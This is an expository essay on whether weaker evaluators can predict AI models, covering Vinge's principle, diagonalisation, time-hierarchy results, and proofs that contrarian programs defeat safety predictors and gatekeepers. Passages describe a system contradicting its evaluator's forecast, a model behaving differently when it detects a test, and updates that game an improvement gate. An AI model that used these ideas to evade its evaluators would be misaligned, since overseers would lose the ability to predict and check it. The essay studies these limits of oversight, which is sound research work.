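# Can a weaker evaluator predict what an AI model will do?

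## What it means to predict a model, and what makes an evaluator weaker

Predicting an AI model means stating, before it runs, something about what it will do. Developers, outside testers and regulators all attempt such predictions when they decide whether a model is safe to release, because they can test it on only a small part of the inputs it will receive in use. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts using examples. Most of the models at issue are language models, which take in text and produce text. Here, the system is the program being predicted, and the evaluator is the person, model or procedure that assesses it. An evaluator is weaker when it has less computing time, knowledge or skill than the system, and prediction then becomes harder. Mathematical proofs rule out some predictions by a weaker evaluator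 and leave others open, so much depends on what the evaluator is trying to predict.

### Four targets

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which gives a formal account of predictability, uses the example of a company that asks a language model to write a marketing speech from an outline. An evaluator could try to predict the exact wording of the speech. It could also predict the probability of each possible output, because a language model usually computes a probability for every possible next token (a fragment of text) and then draws one at random. Or it could predict a property of the output, such as whether the speech follows the outline or contains a lie. The company mostly cares about the result in the world, which is whether the audience buys the product.

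When a model's output is random, an evaluator can know the probability of an output without knowing whether it will occur. If an event has probability 0.7, the best possible forecaster forecasts 0.7 every time. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, even though its probability is exactly right and a perfect score would be 0. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that unlimited computing power does not remove this error. Exact prediction of a language model therefore makes sense only when the random draw is switched off or the evaluator knows the draws.

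In principle, an evaluator could calculate the probability that a model's output will have a given property by adding up the probabilities of all the outputs that have it. In practice, there are too many outputs to add up. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10⁹⁴ different texts of twenty tokens. The evaluator can instead estimate the probability from a sample of outputs, or predict the property directly. Direct prediction is sometimes easy. For example, an evaluator can be fairly sure that a model will refuse a certain request without knowing how it will word the refusal.

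These targets have two standards of success. An exact criterion requires a prediction to match the system's output on every input. An empirical criterion compares predictions with measured behaviour and allows some error, such as two percentage points in a predicted rate.

Even under an empirical criterion, an average may be too coarse to be useful. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that all score 62.5% over a range of roads but differ greatly in how well anyone can predict a single trip. The first system's failures depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a passenger can look at the map and decide whether to get in. For two of the others, no simple rule based on bends and fog fits the failures, so passengers have only the 62.5% average to go on.

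All of this concerns forecasts, which an evaluator makes before the output exists. A judge scores an output after the system has produced it, so it can also use the output itself as evidence. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls forecasters "anticipative" predictors and judges "reactive" ones, and considers the reactive task easier, especially for safety. A content filter that reads a reply before the user sees it is a judge. It can't help someone decide today whether to release a system next month, or help when a system acts faster than anyone can check.

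### Weaker in what?

"Weaker" is ambiguous unless we specify what the evaluator has less of. It may have less time, meaning fewer computing steps before it must answer. It may have less knowledge, for example because it has not seen the training data or the instructions that the deploying company adds to every conversation. Or it may have less skill, so that it does worse at the task even with the same facts and number of steps.

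The remaining weakness, in discrimination, is easier to overlook. Suppose a system answers differently depending on the date at the top of a document, and the evaluator sees only summaries that leave the date out. Two documents that differ only in date can then get different answers from the system but look identical to the evaluator. The evaluator must make the same forecast for both, so under an exact criterion it will be wrong on at least one, no matter how clever it is or how long it thinks.

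These shortages need not come together. A person with a printout of a program may know everything about it and be a billion times too slow. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds the dependence on resources into its definition: the unpredictability of a system is the smallest average error that any predictor within a budget *b* can reach, where the budget may limit computing power, memory, time or data. With F_b for the set of predictors within the budget, p̂ for a predictor's forecast, v for what then happens and S for the error score, this reads

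Q = min over p̂ in F_b of the average of S(p̂, v).

On this definition, whether a system is unpredictable depends on the evaluator. The car that fails on winding roads is predictable to anyone who can fit a simple curve to one variable. The failures of two of the other cars depend on both bends and fog, so they look erratic to an evaluator restricted to one variable.

### Access, and running a copy

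How much an evaluator can learn about a model depends on the access the developer gives it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three levels. Black-box access lets the evaluator send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its next tokens. White-box access gives full access, including to the activations (the intermediate values the network computes), and lets the evaluator train the model further. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently, to mean having a deployed model's logs, prompts and tool records but not its weights.

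*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Charnock and colleagues treat calendar time and information about the model as separate limits. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, two outside testers, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Even a skilled outside evaluator may therefore lack both time and knowledge of the model.

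An evaluator that can freely run a copy of the system can predict its output on any given input by running the copy on that input, even if it cannot read the weights. If the settings and the random draws match, the prediction is perfect. This meets the exact criterion, but a useful predictor should do something a trial run does not. It might use fewer resources than the run. It might give an answer earlier, even before the system exists, as when a company estimates how well a model will perform before paying to train it. Or it might cover cases nobody can try, such as the inputs of millions of future users, or a setting like a live power grid, where the trial itself could cause a real accident.

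Whether predicting a program's output can take fewer steps than running the program is a question about programs in general, not just AI models. A program is a finite list of instructions that turns an input into an output. Its running time is the number of steps this takes, which usually grows with the length of the input. A time budget is the number of steps that a program or an evaluator may take before it must answer. One program can simulate another by taking the other program's text and an input, then carrying out the instructions one by one. A plain step-by-step simulation takes longer than the original run because the simulator must look up each instruction before executing it. An evaluator with a budget of a million steps therefore cannot finish such a simulation of a system that runs for ten million steps.

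An evaluator with less time than a program takes to run may still find a shortcut. Consider a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, one at a time. For *n* = 1,000,000 it performs about a million additions. An evaluator who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 gets the same answer, 500,000,500,000, from one addition, one multiplication and one division. Some programs therefore take far less computation to predict than to run, and an evaluator can use knowledge to make up for having less time. The proofs that not every program has such a shortcut use the fact that a program is itself a piece of text and can therefore serve as an input, even to itself. For example, a program that counts words can count the words in its own code. This also makes it possible to write a contrarian program, which runs a given predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted.

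### Chess and Vinge's principle

One way an evaluator can be weaker is by having less skill than the model. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, states that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Chess is the usual example. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once proposed a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor turned it down, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

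A club chess player can't always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If she could predict its move in any position, she could play that move in her own games. She would then play as well as Deep Blue, which contradicts the premise that she is the weaker player. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives the same proof by contradiction for a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person.

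The proof rules out only a forecaster who is right in every position, or at least in every position where the choice matters. A club player might predict nine in ten of Deep Blue's moves, since many chess moves are obvious, and still lose every game because of the moves they missed. High average accuracy is therefore consistent with the principle, and Yampolskiy himself says that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible.

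The proof also depends on a time limit. In a comment under the Arbital entry, a reader objects that a person could work through Deep Blue's computations by hand and so obtain every move. The objection is correct, and such a person would also play as well as Deep Blue in a game where each move could take longer than a human life. The principle limits prediction only within a fixed time, so it doesn't apply to anyone who has a copy of the system and no deadline.

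You can believe that a player is strong without being able to say what the player will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, discussed this in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. Asked to guess the next move of Kasparov or of a lesser grandmaster, he would look for the best move he could find and give the same answer for both. His beliefs about the two players differ in how he expects their games to end. Suppose a player picks each move at random, using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's moves. Your forecast for any single turn would be the same for this player and for Deep Blue, but you would still bet on Deep Blue to win and on the random player to lose. Becoming surer of the result and less sure of the next move as a player gets stronger is called Vingean uncertainty.

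Chess federations put numbers on it every month. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised, gives each player a rating and forecasts results from the difference between two ratings. If player A has rating R_A and player B has R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts one half. For a player 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The official table of the world chess federation, FIDE (2023), comes from a slightly different curve and gives 0.92 for the same gap. Over a match the forecast firms up further. If draws never happened and the games were independent, the stronger player would fail to win a ten-game match outright only about once in a thousand times.

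The rating formula doesn't refer to moves, so someone who has never learned the rules of chess can use it to forecast grandmasters' results within its margin of error. But the forecaster needs the record of past games, and the next game has to resemble them, with the same rules, comparable opponents, and a player who is still trying to win. Because ratings are calculated from past results, they don't predict the outcome of a new kind of contest.

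### Is prediction the basic problem?

Yudkowsky draws a hopeful conclusion from the same example. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves against Kasparov, but they had good reason to run it anyway. They knew how it searched through possible continuations and what it selected for, so they could conclude that it would try to win. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky holds more generally that an agent that designs another agent, or rewrites its own code, has to approve the design without knowing the exact actions that will follow. It must rely on general statements of the form "every action that the successor takes will satisfy this condition", without listing the actions. This is a claim about what to aim for. *Vingean Reflection*, a technical report by Fallenstein and Soares from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the task of making an agent's reasoning about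 far more intelligent future versions of itself reliable, and Yudkowsky described the mathematical work on this task as only slowly getting started.

In an essay for a contest on AI risk, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that this leaves out the hard part. They define the prediction problem as finding methods to tell whether running a given AI system will lead to outcomes within some acceptable set. The set might contain every future in which humanity survives, or only those in which the system does not lie to its operators. They consider this problem more basic than alignment, the problem of building systems whose values match ours, because we can't know that a system is aligned without first knowing what it will work towards. They suspect that the prediction problem has no solution.

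They agree that predicting every output of a system would defeat the purpose of having it, so they do not ask for a list of actions. But they dispute that knowing the system's goal is enough, and they ask where that knowledge could come from. If a "goal" is just a summary of what the system tends to do, then anyone who knows the goal has already predicted the behaviour. If the system picked up its goal in training, nobody can be sure what it picked up. A robot that learned to find a red square in a maze may have learned to like red floors, and may start painting once it gets hold of paint. If engineers wrote the goal in by hand, prediction would be solved, but the systems most likely to reach general intelligence do not work like that. This seems right as far as it goes, and it weakens the Deep Blue analogy considerably, because IBM's programmers had written the search they were reasoning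 about, while the developers of a language model have not written its weights.

Their argument that the problem is insoluble is more doubtful. A useful safety predictor has to be simpler than the system it assesses. A sufficiently intelligent system can use any mechanism much simpler than itself, so it could apply the predictor to itself and learn the outcome of its own deliberation before deliberating. But no intelligent system can foresee that outcome with certainty, so there is no such predictor. They offer no proof of the premise about deliberation, only its intuitive plausibility, and it is too strong as stated. A chess program that chooses only from a list of legal moves can be certain in advance that its choice will be legal without knowing which move it will be. A safety predictor would likewise have to establish with certainty a property of the system's choices. Whether "does not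 harm people" can be built into a system as firmly as "plays a legal move" is an engineering question that the argument doesn't settle.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that the argument does not cover probabilistic predictions. People often forecast their own decisions, and someone can be confident, without thinking it over, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to probabilistic safety predictors by citing the good regulator theorem, a result from control theory that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. On this argument, an evaluator would have to be about as complex as the AI system and would need about as much checking. But the theorem is about control, and forecasting results can require much less, as with the Elo formula, which uses two numbers. Their other demand, for a probabilistic method whose errors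 provably stay within a margin fixed in advance, is harder to dismiss. They consider this necessary because the stakes are so high, and they know of no such method for systems likely to reach general intelligence.

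## Time-bounded diagonalisation: why every predictor fails on some program

A contrarian program defeats a predictor by running it and then doing the opposite of what it forecasts. Mathematicians call this kind of proof diagonalisation, after an argument that Georg Cantor published in 1891. Suppose someone claims to have listed every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. We can write the sequences in rows and make a new sequence by flipping the first digit of the first row, the second digit of the second row, and so on down the diagonal. The new sequence differs from the first row in the first place, from the second row in the second place, and so on, so the list did not contain it. In proofs about prediction, the rows are programs, and the contrarian program does the flipping.

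### The halting argument

In 1936 Alan Turing used diagonalisation to show that no program can predict, for every program, whether it will ever stop. In the usual modern version, H is a predictor that reads the text of any program together with an input. Suppose that H always answers eventually, and is always right about whether the program would stop on that input. A programmer could then use H to write a contrarian program D:

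1. D takes the text of some program, x, as its input.
2. D runs H to find out whether program x would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop.
4. If H outputs "never stops", D stops.

Suppose D is run on its own text. If H outputs "stops", D loops forever. If H outputs "never stops", D stops. H is wrong either way, so no predictor can always answer and always be right.

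The proof places no limit on H's running time, so H would fail even if it could take a thousand years over each answer. The proof does require H to answer every time. A predictor that may output "don't know" can avoid ever being wrong, and can still give the right answer for the many programs where it is easy to find. H must also be a program, because D has to contain a copy of it.

### The same argument with a deadline

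Evaluators usually have to answer by some date, and the argument works for them too. Suppose that a predictor P has a budget of t steps in which to forecast whether a program will output 0 or 1. The contrarian program then works like this:

1. It contains a copy of P and can reproduce its own text. (A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a programmer can arrange this.)
2. It runs P on that text, which takes at most t steps.
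3. It outputs 1 if P forecast 0, and 0 if P forecast 1.

The whole run takes at most t + c steps, where c is the small fixed number needed to start P and flip its answer. Simulating the contrarian program wouldn't let P predict it, because the simulation would take more than t steps. A larger budget would let P predict this program, but a programmer could then build a new contrarian program around the improved P.

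If the predictor has a budget of a billion steps and c = 50, the contrarian program finishes after at most 1,000,000,050 steps. An evaluator can therefore fail to predict a system that has almost the same computing time.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) ran contrarian programs against eight automatic gatekeepers. Each gatekeeper had to decide whether a program would perform a forbidden operation within T steps. The contrarian program ran the gatekeeper on its own code, performed the operation if the verdict was "permitted", and stayed idle otherwise. One gatekeeper simulated the program for half of the T steps before deciding. With T = 1,024, it answered after 513 steps, and the contrarian program performed the forbidden operation at step 515. Only the gatekeeper that simulated the program for all T steps was right at all eight values of T. The other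 seven, including one that searched the code for the forbidden operation and one that flipped a coin, were wrong every time.

Each of these contrarian programs targets a single predictor. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a stronger result, the time hierarchy theorem, in which every predictor within a given time budget gets the same program wrong on some input. There are infinitely many such predictors, so the program reads the one it will contradict from its input. It treats the input as the text of a predictor, interprets that predictor on the same text, and outputs the opposite of the result. Every predictor within the budget is therefore wrong about what the program does when given the predictor's own text. If a text is too short for the interpretation to finish in time, it can be lengthened with comments, which don't change what the predictor does but increase the budget,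 because the budget grows with the length of the input.

Hartmanis and Stearns worked with Turing machines, simplified computers that store data on tapes, and their interpreter could take about t² steps to carry out t steps of another machine. In 1966 Hennie and Stearns reduced this to about t log t. In its modern form the theorem covers two budgets, t₁(n) and t₂(n), that depend on the length n of the input, where t₂ is a budget that a program can time itself against. If

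t₁(n) log t₁(n) / t₂(n) → 0 as n grows,

then some problem has a solution within t₂(n) steps but none within t₁(n) steps.

For a budget of a billion steps, the base-2 logarithm is about 30, so the all-purpose contrarian program would need about 30 billion steps, multiplied by some constant. The single-target program needed a billion and 50. The theorem concerns growing budgets, so a figure for one budget is only an illustration. The extra factor comes from making the program all-purpose, and it also depends on the type of machine. Pérez-Acle notes that simulation multiplies the number of steps by only a constant on random-access machines, which can jump straight to any place in memory as ordinary computers do.

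Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies the theorem to anything that makes yes-or-no decisions by a deadline, including a dog that must fight if it hasn't decided to flee in time. The argument uses a table with a row for each decider and a column for each problem. Each entry is the decision reached within T steps, and no decision counts as "no". If one method could work out any entry within T steps, a decider could use it to look up the diagonal entries and reverse them. That decider has its own row, and where the row meets the diagonal, its decision would have to be the opposite of itself. So a method that works for every decider must sometimes take longer than T steps.

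The proof doesn't support Lloyd's broader claim that anyone who wants to know a decision beforehand must put in at least as much effort as the decider. It applies only to methods that have to work for every decider. Particular deciders can be much easier to predict, as the formula for adding up whole numbers shows.

### Who is being contradicted

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) let the predictor decline to answer. Given a program, an input and a time limit T, it outputs "stops within T", "does not stop within T" or "don't know". They call the predictor accurate if it never gives a false answer, and "don't know" never counts as false. Their contrarian program runs the predictor on its own code. It stops at once if the predictor outputs "does not stop within T", and otherwise loops forever.

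Suppose the predictor is accurate. The contrarian program can stop only after the predictor outputs "does not stop within T". If the program then stopped within T steps, that output would be false, contradicting the assumption that the predictor is accurate. So the contrarian program does not stop within T steps.

The predictor can't output this conclusion within T − c steps. If it did, the contrarian program would need only c more steps to stop, so it would stop within T steps and make the conclusion false. An accurate predictor that runs for at most T − c steps must therefore output "don't know". With more than T steps, it could give the right answer, because the contrarian program would then stop too late to make that answer false.

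Anyone who trusts the predictor to be accurate can follow this reasoning in a minute and prove what the predictor can't output, even if T is a billion and the predictor has nearly a billion steps. The person can do this with far less computing power because the contrarian program runs the predictor, not the person. If the program ran a copy of the person's reasoning and waited for a verdict, the same limit would apply to the person. The limit therefore depends on whose forecast the program contradicts, and a less capable outsider may not be subject to it.

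Panigrahy and Sharan present the result as a conflict between accuracy, trust and "human-level reasoning", which they define as the ability to solve every case for which a human has a proof. Their outsider's proof assumes that the predictor is accurate, and it fails if the predictor isn't. Another AI system that the contrarian program doesn't run could also give the answer, although it would have a contrarian program of its own. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people have some insight that machines lack. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued for something like this on the basis of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and critics replied that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound either.

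The problem remains when the predictor gives probabilities instead of definite answers. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a randomised predictor. They call it calibrated if, whenever it outputs "stops" with some probability p above zero, the program's real chance of stopping is within 0.25 of p. The same tolerance applies to "does not stop". The new contrarian program runs the predictor repeatedly until it has determined whether p is above or below one half, with at most a 1% chance of error. It then loops forever if p is above one half and stops if p is below.

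If the predictor outputs p = 0.7, the program stops with probability at most 0.01, so the prediction is off by at least 0.69. If p = 0.3, the program stops with probability at least 0.99, and the error is again at least 0.69. If p = 0.5, the repeated test usually never produces a result, so the program stops with probability at most 0.1 and the error is at least 0.4. The only value left is p = 0, where the program stops with probability at least 0.99. A calibrated predictor can therefore never output "stops" for a program that almost certainly stops.

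Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem states that the predictor must always abstain on this program. Their proof establishes slightly less, because a predictor that output "does not stop" in up to about a quarter of its runs would also be within the tolerance of 0.25. Either predictor would be useless here. The contrarian program needs much more computing time than before, because it must run the predictor many times. The number of runs grows roughly with 1/ε², where ε is the distance between p and one half. At p = 0.6 it needs something like hundreds of runs, compared with one for a definite forecast.

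### Who finishes first?

Philosophers had a similar argument about people in the 1960s. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, starts from forecasts that defeat themselves. For example, an insurer refuses to cover a driver with a bad record, and the driver, realising that the insurer expects another crash, drives more carefully. Scriven then considers someone who is never told the forecast but can work it out. He has at least two options and wants most of all to prove the forecaster wrong. He also has all the forecaster's information and enough time to work out what it implies before he chooses. If the information implied that he would take a certain option, he would find this out and take another. So the information implies either a false forecast or no forecast at all.

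Scriven thinks that statistical forecasts fail too. If the forecaster concludes that someone will choose from the first half of the options r% of the time, the chooser can do so (100 − r)% of the time. This doesn't work when r = 50, because both figures are the same, but the chooser could then choose from the first half every time. However, a chooser with n options can be sure of proving only n − 1 forecasters wrong. With two options, for example, two forecasters who predict different choices can't both be wrong.

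*Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, a 1966 reply by Lewis and Richardson, shows that Scriven's argument assumes that the forecaster has enough time to finish the forecast and the chooser has enough time to finish duplicating it. If the forecaster runs out of time, the failure only shows that this forecaster was too slow. How much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. For any given chooser, some forecaster could have enough time, and vice versa, but it doesn't follow that both can have enough time against each other. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that they can, and since the premise leads to Scriven's conclusion, they take the argument as a proof that the premise is false.

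It's easy to show that Lewis and Richardson are right about programs that predict by simulation. Let the forecaster take F steps and the chooser C steps. If the forecaster simulates the chooser's whole run and then announces a result, F is larger than C. If the chooser simulates the forecaster's whole run and then does the opposite, C is larger than F. These can't both be true, so two parties with equal budgets can't each finish simulating the other. If both try, each simulates the other's attempt to simulate it, and both run out of time. Equal parties may still predict each other by other means. For example, if two identical programs each output 1 when the other's text matches their own, each can predict the other's output with certainty without simulating anything.

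The premise is also unnecessary if the chooser can learn the forecast with less computation, for example because the forecaster publishes it. Scriven's argument then works, but it covers far from all forecasts of human behaviour. In a note, Lewis and Richardson accept that every possible forecaster has some chooser who can defeat it, but they deny that this gives Scriven the single chooser he wanted, who can defeat every possible forecaster. The time hierarchy theorem falls between these two claims, since it gives one program that defeats every predictor whose time budget is sufficiently smaller than its own.

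Even a system that could contradict its evaluators might have reasons not to. Vladimir Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) describes agents whose decision procedure includes a "diagonal step", in which they simulate a predictor and act against whatever it concludes. He notes that this works against ordinary predictors as well as impossible universal ones, if the agent knows in enough detail what the predictor does and has the resources to run it. The predictor can avoid being wrong by forecasting only what it can prove. It will then find no proof and make no forecast, much as Panigrahy and Sharan's accurate predictor has to abstain.

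Nesov's agents sometimes apply the diagonal step to forecasts of their own decisions. Some proposed agents choose by proving statements such as "if I take this action, I will get this much". An agent that has proved it won't take an action can prove any consequence of taking it, since a false assumption implies everything. It might prove that a good option would yield nothing, reject the option, and so make the assumption false. To prevent this, the agent can run its own proof search for a fixed number of steps and do the opposite of any decision the search proves it will make. If the search proves only true statements, it can't find a proof of what the agent will decide within those steps, and the agent can compare its options properly.

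Nesov also considers an agent that would do better if a weaker predictor could forecast it. In Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment from decision theory, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds 1,000 dollars. The closed box holds a million dollars if a predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A powerful agent can simulate a weak predictor and learn what is in the closed box, after which taking both boxes always looks better. The predictor must therefore forecast that the agent will take both, and the agent gets 1,000 dollars. Nesov suggests that the agent could decide early, before it has worked out the predictor's forecast, and so stay simple enough for the predictor to reason about. In the comments, Wei Dai doubted that the agent could avoid learning the forecast, and Nesov listed a formal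 proof as an open problem.

### What a real system would need

All these proofs establish that every predictor fails on some program. They don't establish that a particular AI model is hard to predict. For a model to defeat its evaluator by this route, it would need:

- the evaluator's forecast, or else the procedure and information that produce it;
- enough computing time to run that procedure before acting, if it has only the procedure;
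- a disposition to do something other than what the evaluator forecast.

A system needs much less computation to contradict a forecast it has been given than to run the evaluator's forecasting procedure itself. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that an evaluator expects it to answer "yes", and instructs it to give the opposite answer. A chatbot that follows instructions is then a contrarian program for that one forecast. An evaluator who sees the whole prompt can still correctly forecast "no", as long as nobody adds this new forecast to the prompt. Evaluators can therefore partly protect themselves by keeping their forecasts from the system.

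In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) examine this kind of secrecy for an automatic gate that accepts or rejects changes to an AI agent. Hiding the gate's code stops an outsider from building the contrarian program directly. But the program still exists, so the gate still can't be right about everything, and someone who sees enough of its decisions can learn to predict them. Adding randomness doesn't remove the limit either. If the gate's chance of error on every input is at most one third, an ordinary program can try every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority verdict, and there is a contrarian program for that one too.

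An evaluator makes far fewer errors on programs that weren't designed to defeat it. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% performed the forbidden operation. An 8-step test missed none of these violations among the shortest programs but 30.2% among the longest. The share missed among the longest fell to 2.9% with a 16-step test and 0.2% with a 32-step test. A 128-step test missed none at any length. Random instruction sequences are not a sample of the software that people or AI agents write, so these rates don't carry over to real systems. They do show that a short test can be reliable on a large population even though some program defeats it. A model that changes its behaviour when it detects a test is a separate problem, because it can do this without access to the evaluator's prediction.

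### Safety properties

An evaluator concerned with safety wants to know whether a program ever does something harmful, and cares little whether it stops. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, extends the halting result to such questions. It covers every property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack. No program can always decide correctly whether a given program has such a property. Panigrahy and Sharan's version uses a contrarian program that acts like a harmful program if the evaluator certifies it as harmless, and like a harmless one otherwise. An accurate evaluator can never certify this program, so the program is in fact harmless. The proof assumes that running the evaluator is itself harmless.

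Alfonseca and colleagues used a different construction in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). Their program runs another program, then does harm if that program stops. Anyone who could always tell whether it will do harm could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This rules out a universal test for harm, but it doesn't prevent an evaluator from establishing that one particular program is harmless.

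Pérez-Acle uses the same construction to ask what a gatekeeper could establish with evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. Programs must not "open the safe", which stands for any forbidden operation. The gatekeeper can confirm a violation by running the program until the safe opens, but no finite run can confirm that it will never open. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which has been an open question since the eighteenth century. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program passes any test anyone could realistically run.

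He also proves that a rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program must fail to certify some safe program about as long as the rulebook itself. That program searches for evidence that would lead the rulebook to certify it, and opens the safe if it finds any. Since the rulebook never certifies an unsafe program, the search finds nothing and the safe stays shut.

With a time limit, all of this becomes decidable. To find out whether a program opens the safe within T steps, the gatekeeper runs it for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't do damage. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in every case, because the contrarian program for a faster checker would act before the limit. The time limit therefore helps an evaluator with at least as much computing time as the system, but not one with much less.

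Any real computer has finite memory, so in principle every such question about it has a limit of this kind, but the limit can be enormous. A machine with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, and a checker that is always right about programs on such machines would need roughly that many steps for some of them. In practice, a developer who caps the length of a language model's replies knows that the model will stop, and can find out what it does with one prompt by running it. But there are far too many possible prompts to try them all and confirm that the model never does harm.

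Moser and colleagues explain how a time limit defeats the contrarian program. Without one, someone can propose a change that improves an agent if the gate rejects it and doesn't if the gate accepts it, so the gate's decision is wrong either way. Suppose instead that the gate counts only results produced within T steps and considers a fixed number of proposals. It simulates each proposal for up to T steps, so its own run takes longer than T. A proposal that contains the gate and waits for its decision will therefore miss the deadline and score zero. The gate can then find a proposal with a better score whenever there is one on its list, but it has to run the proposals to do so.

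This guarantee covers only what happens before the deadline. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each pass the gate as an improvement but make the agent worse. Suppose an agent can solve all ten tasks in a test but takes slightly too long on each, so it scores zero. The first update makes it fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. Its score rises to one, while the number of tasks it can solve given enough time falls to nine. After five such updates, it scores five and can solve only five tasks. None of these programs contains a copy of the gate or does the opposite of its verdict. A longer test would expose the decline, so Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger time budget.

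Gatekeepers can avoid running every program in full if they are willing to reject some safe ones. Linux does this with eBPF programs, which are small extensions that run inside its core. A verifier checks each program first and admits only those it can prove safe. This works because programmers can rewrite a rejected program until the verifier accepts it. A developer checking whether a finished language model is safe is less able to use this approach, because rejecting every model that is hard to analyse could mean rejecting the one they have just trained.

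## Limits that do not depend on self-reference

A contrarian program can defeat its evaluator only if it has the evaluator's forecast or can work it out. Other systems are hard to predict even though they contain no information about the evaluator. Their task may take a lot of computation on almost every input, or there may be no faster way to predict their behaviour than to run them. The evaluator may also be unable to detect a difference that the system responds to.

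### Problems that are hard on most inputs

The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that a predictor with too little time makes errors, but these could be extremely rare. In the usual proof, the program being predicted does the opposite of what the predictor outputs only on inputs that begin with the predictor's own code. *On Average Time Hierarchies* (Goldmann, Grape and Håstad, 1997) calculates that if this code is 1,000 bits long, such inputs make up one in 2¹⁰⁰², so they would almost never come up by chance.

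Goldmann and colleagues then gave a problem that is hard on nearly all inputs. It asks whether a string lacks any simple pattern. An input of n bits consists of a short string x, about c log n bits long for some constant c, and a remainder y. The answer is "yes" if no program of at most log |x| bits can produce x from y within T(n) steps, where |x| is the length of x. Their theorem holds for any c and any T that a program can time itself against:

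- A Turing machine with several tapes can solve the problem in O(T(n) log n (log log n)²) steps, meaning at most a constant multiple of that expression.
- Every such machine that solves the problem needs Ω(T(n) / (n^c log T(n))) steps, meaning at least a constant multiple, on a fraction 1 − 2n^(−c) c log n of all inputs.

If some machine were fast on more inputs than this, a programmer could use it to check each possible x in turn until it certified one as patternless. But this search would be a short, fast program that produces x, so x would have a simple pattern after all.

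For c = 2 and inputs of 1,000 bits, the formula implies that the problem is hard on all but about 40 inputs in a million. But there are so few short programs that only about 40 strings in a million can have a simple pattern, so a program that always answers "yes" is right on all the others without computing anything. The theorem limits programs that solve the problem exactly, but it doesn't limit how often a fast program can be right.

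Wilber (1983), in *Randomness and the density of hard problems*, proved that for any given time limit, there are yes-or-no problems that can be solved in slightly more time, but on which any program that stays within the limit is right on only half of all inputs, no better than a coin toss. He calls these problems random with respect to the class of problems solvable within the limit. He also showed how to generate sequences of 0s and 1s that look random to every prediction algorithm within a time limit, using only slightly more time than the limit allows.

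Fortnow and Santhanam (2007), in *Time Hierarchies*, a survey of the field, credit Wilber with the first separation of this kind. They credit a much stronger limit on guessing to Goldreich and Wigderson (2000), in *On Pseudorandomness with respect to Deterministic Observers*. Goldreich and Wigderson's theorem compares exponential time, where the number of steps can grow like 2ⁿ or a fixed power of it, with polynomial time, where it grows no faster than some fixed power of n. There is a yes-or-no problem P, solvable in exponential time, such that every polynomial-time program M without access to random numbers satisfies

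Pr[M(x) = P(x)] < 1/2 + 2^(−n/3)

for all sufficiently large n, where x is a random string of n bits.

To illustrate the proof, suppose n = 30, which gives about a billion possible inputs, and we want to defeat 1,000 fast programs. Each program's answers form a row of a billion 0s and 1s, and we need a new row that agrees with each of them in fewer than about 50.1% of places. A row of coin tosses would almost certainly work, but a program without randomness has to search for one. Goldreich and Wigderson search a list of rows in which any two places behave like independent coin tosses. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum strays from its average, shows that fewer than one row in 1,024 agrees too often with any given program. Fewer than 1,000 in 1,024 rows therefore agree too often with at least one of the 1,000 programs, and any remaining row defeats them all. The construction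 covers more programs as inputs get longer, so it eventually covers every fast program.

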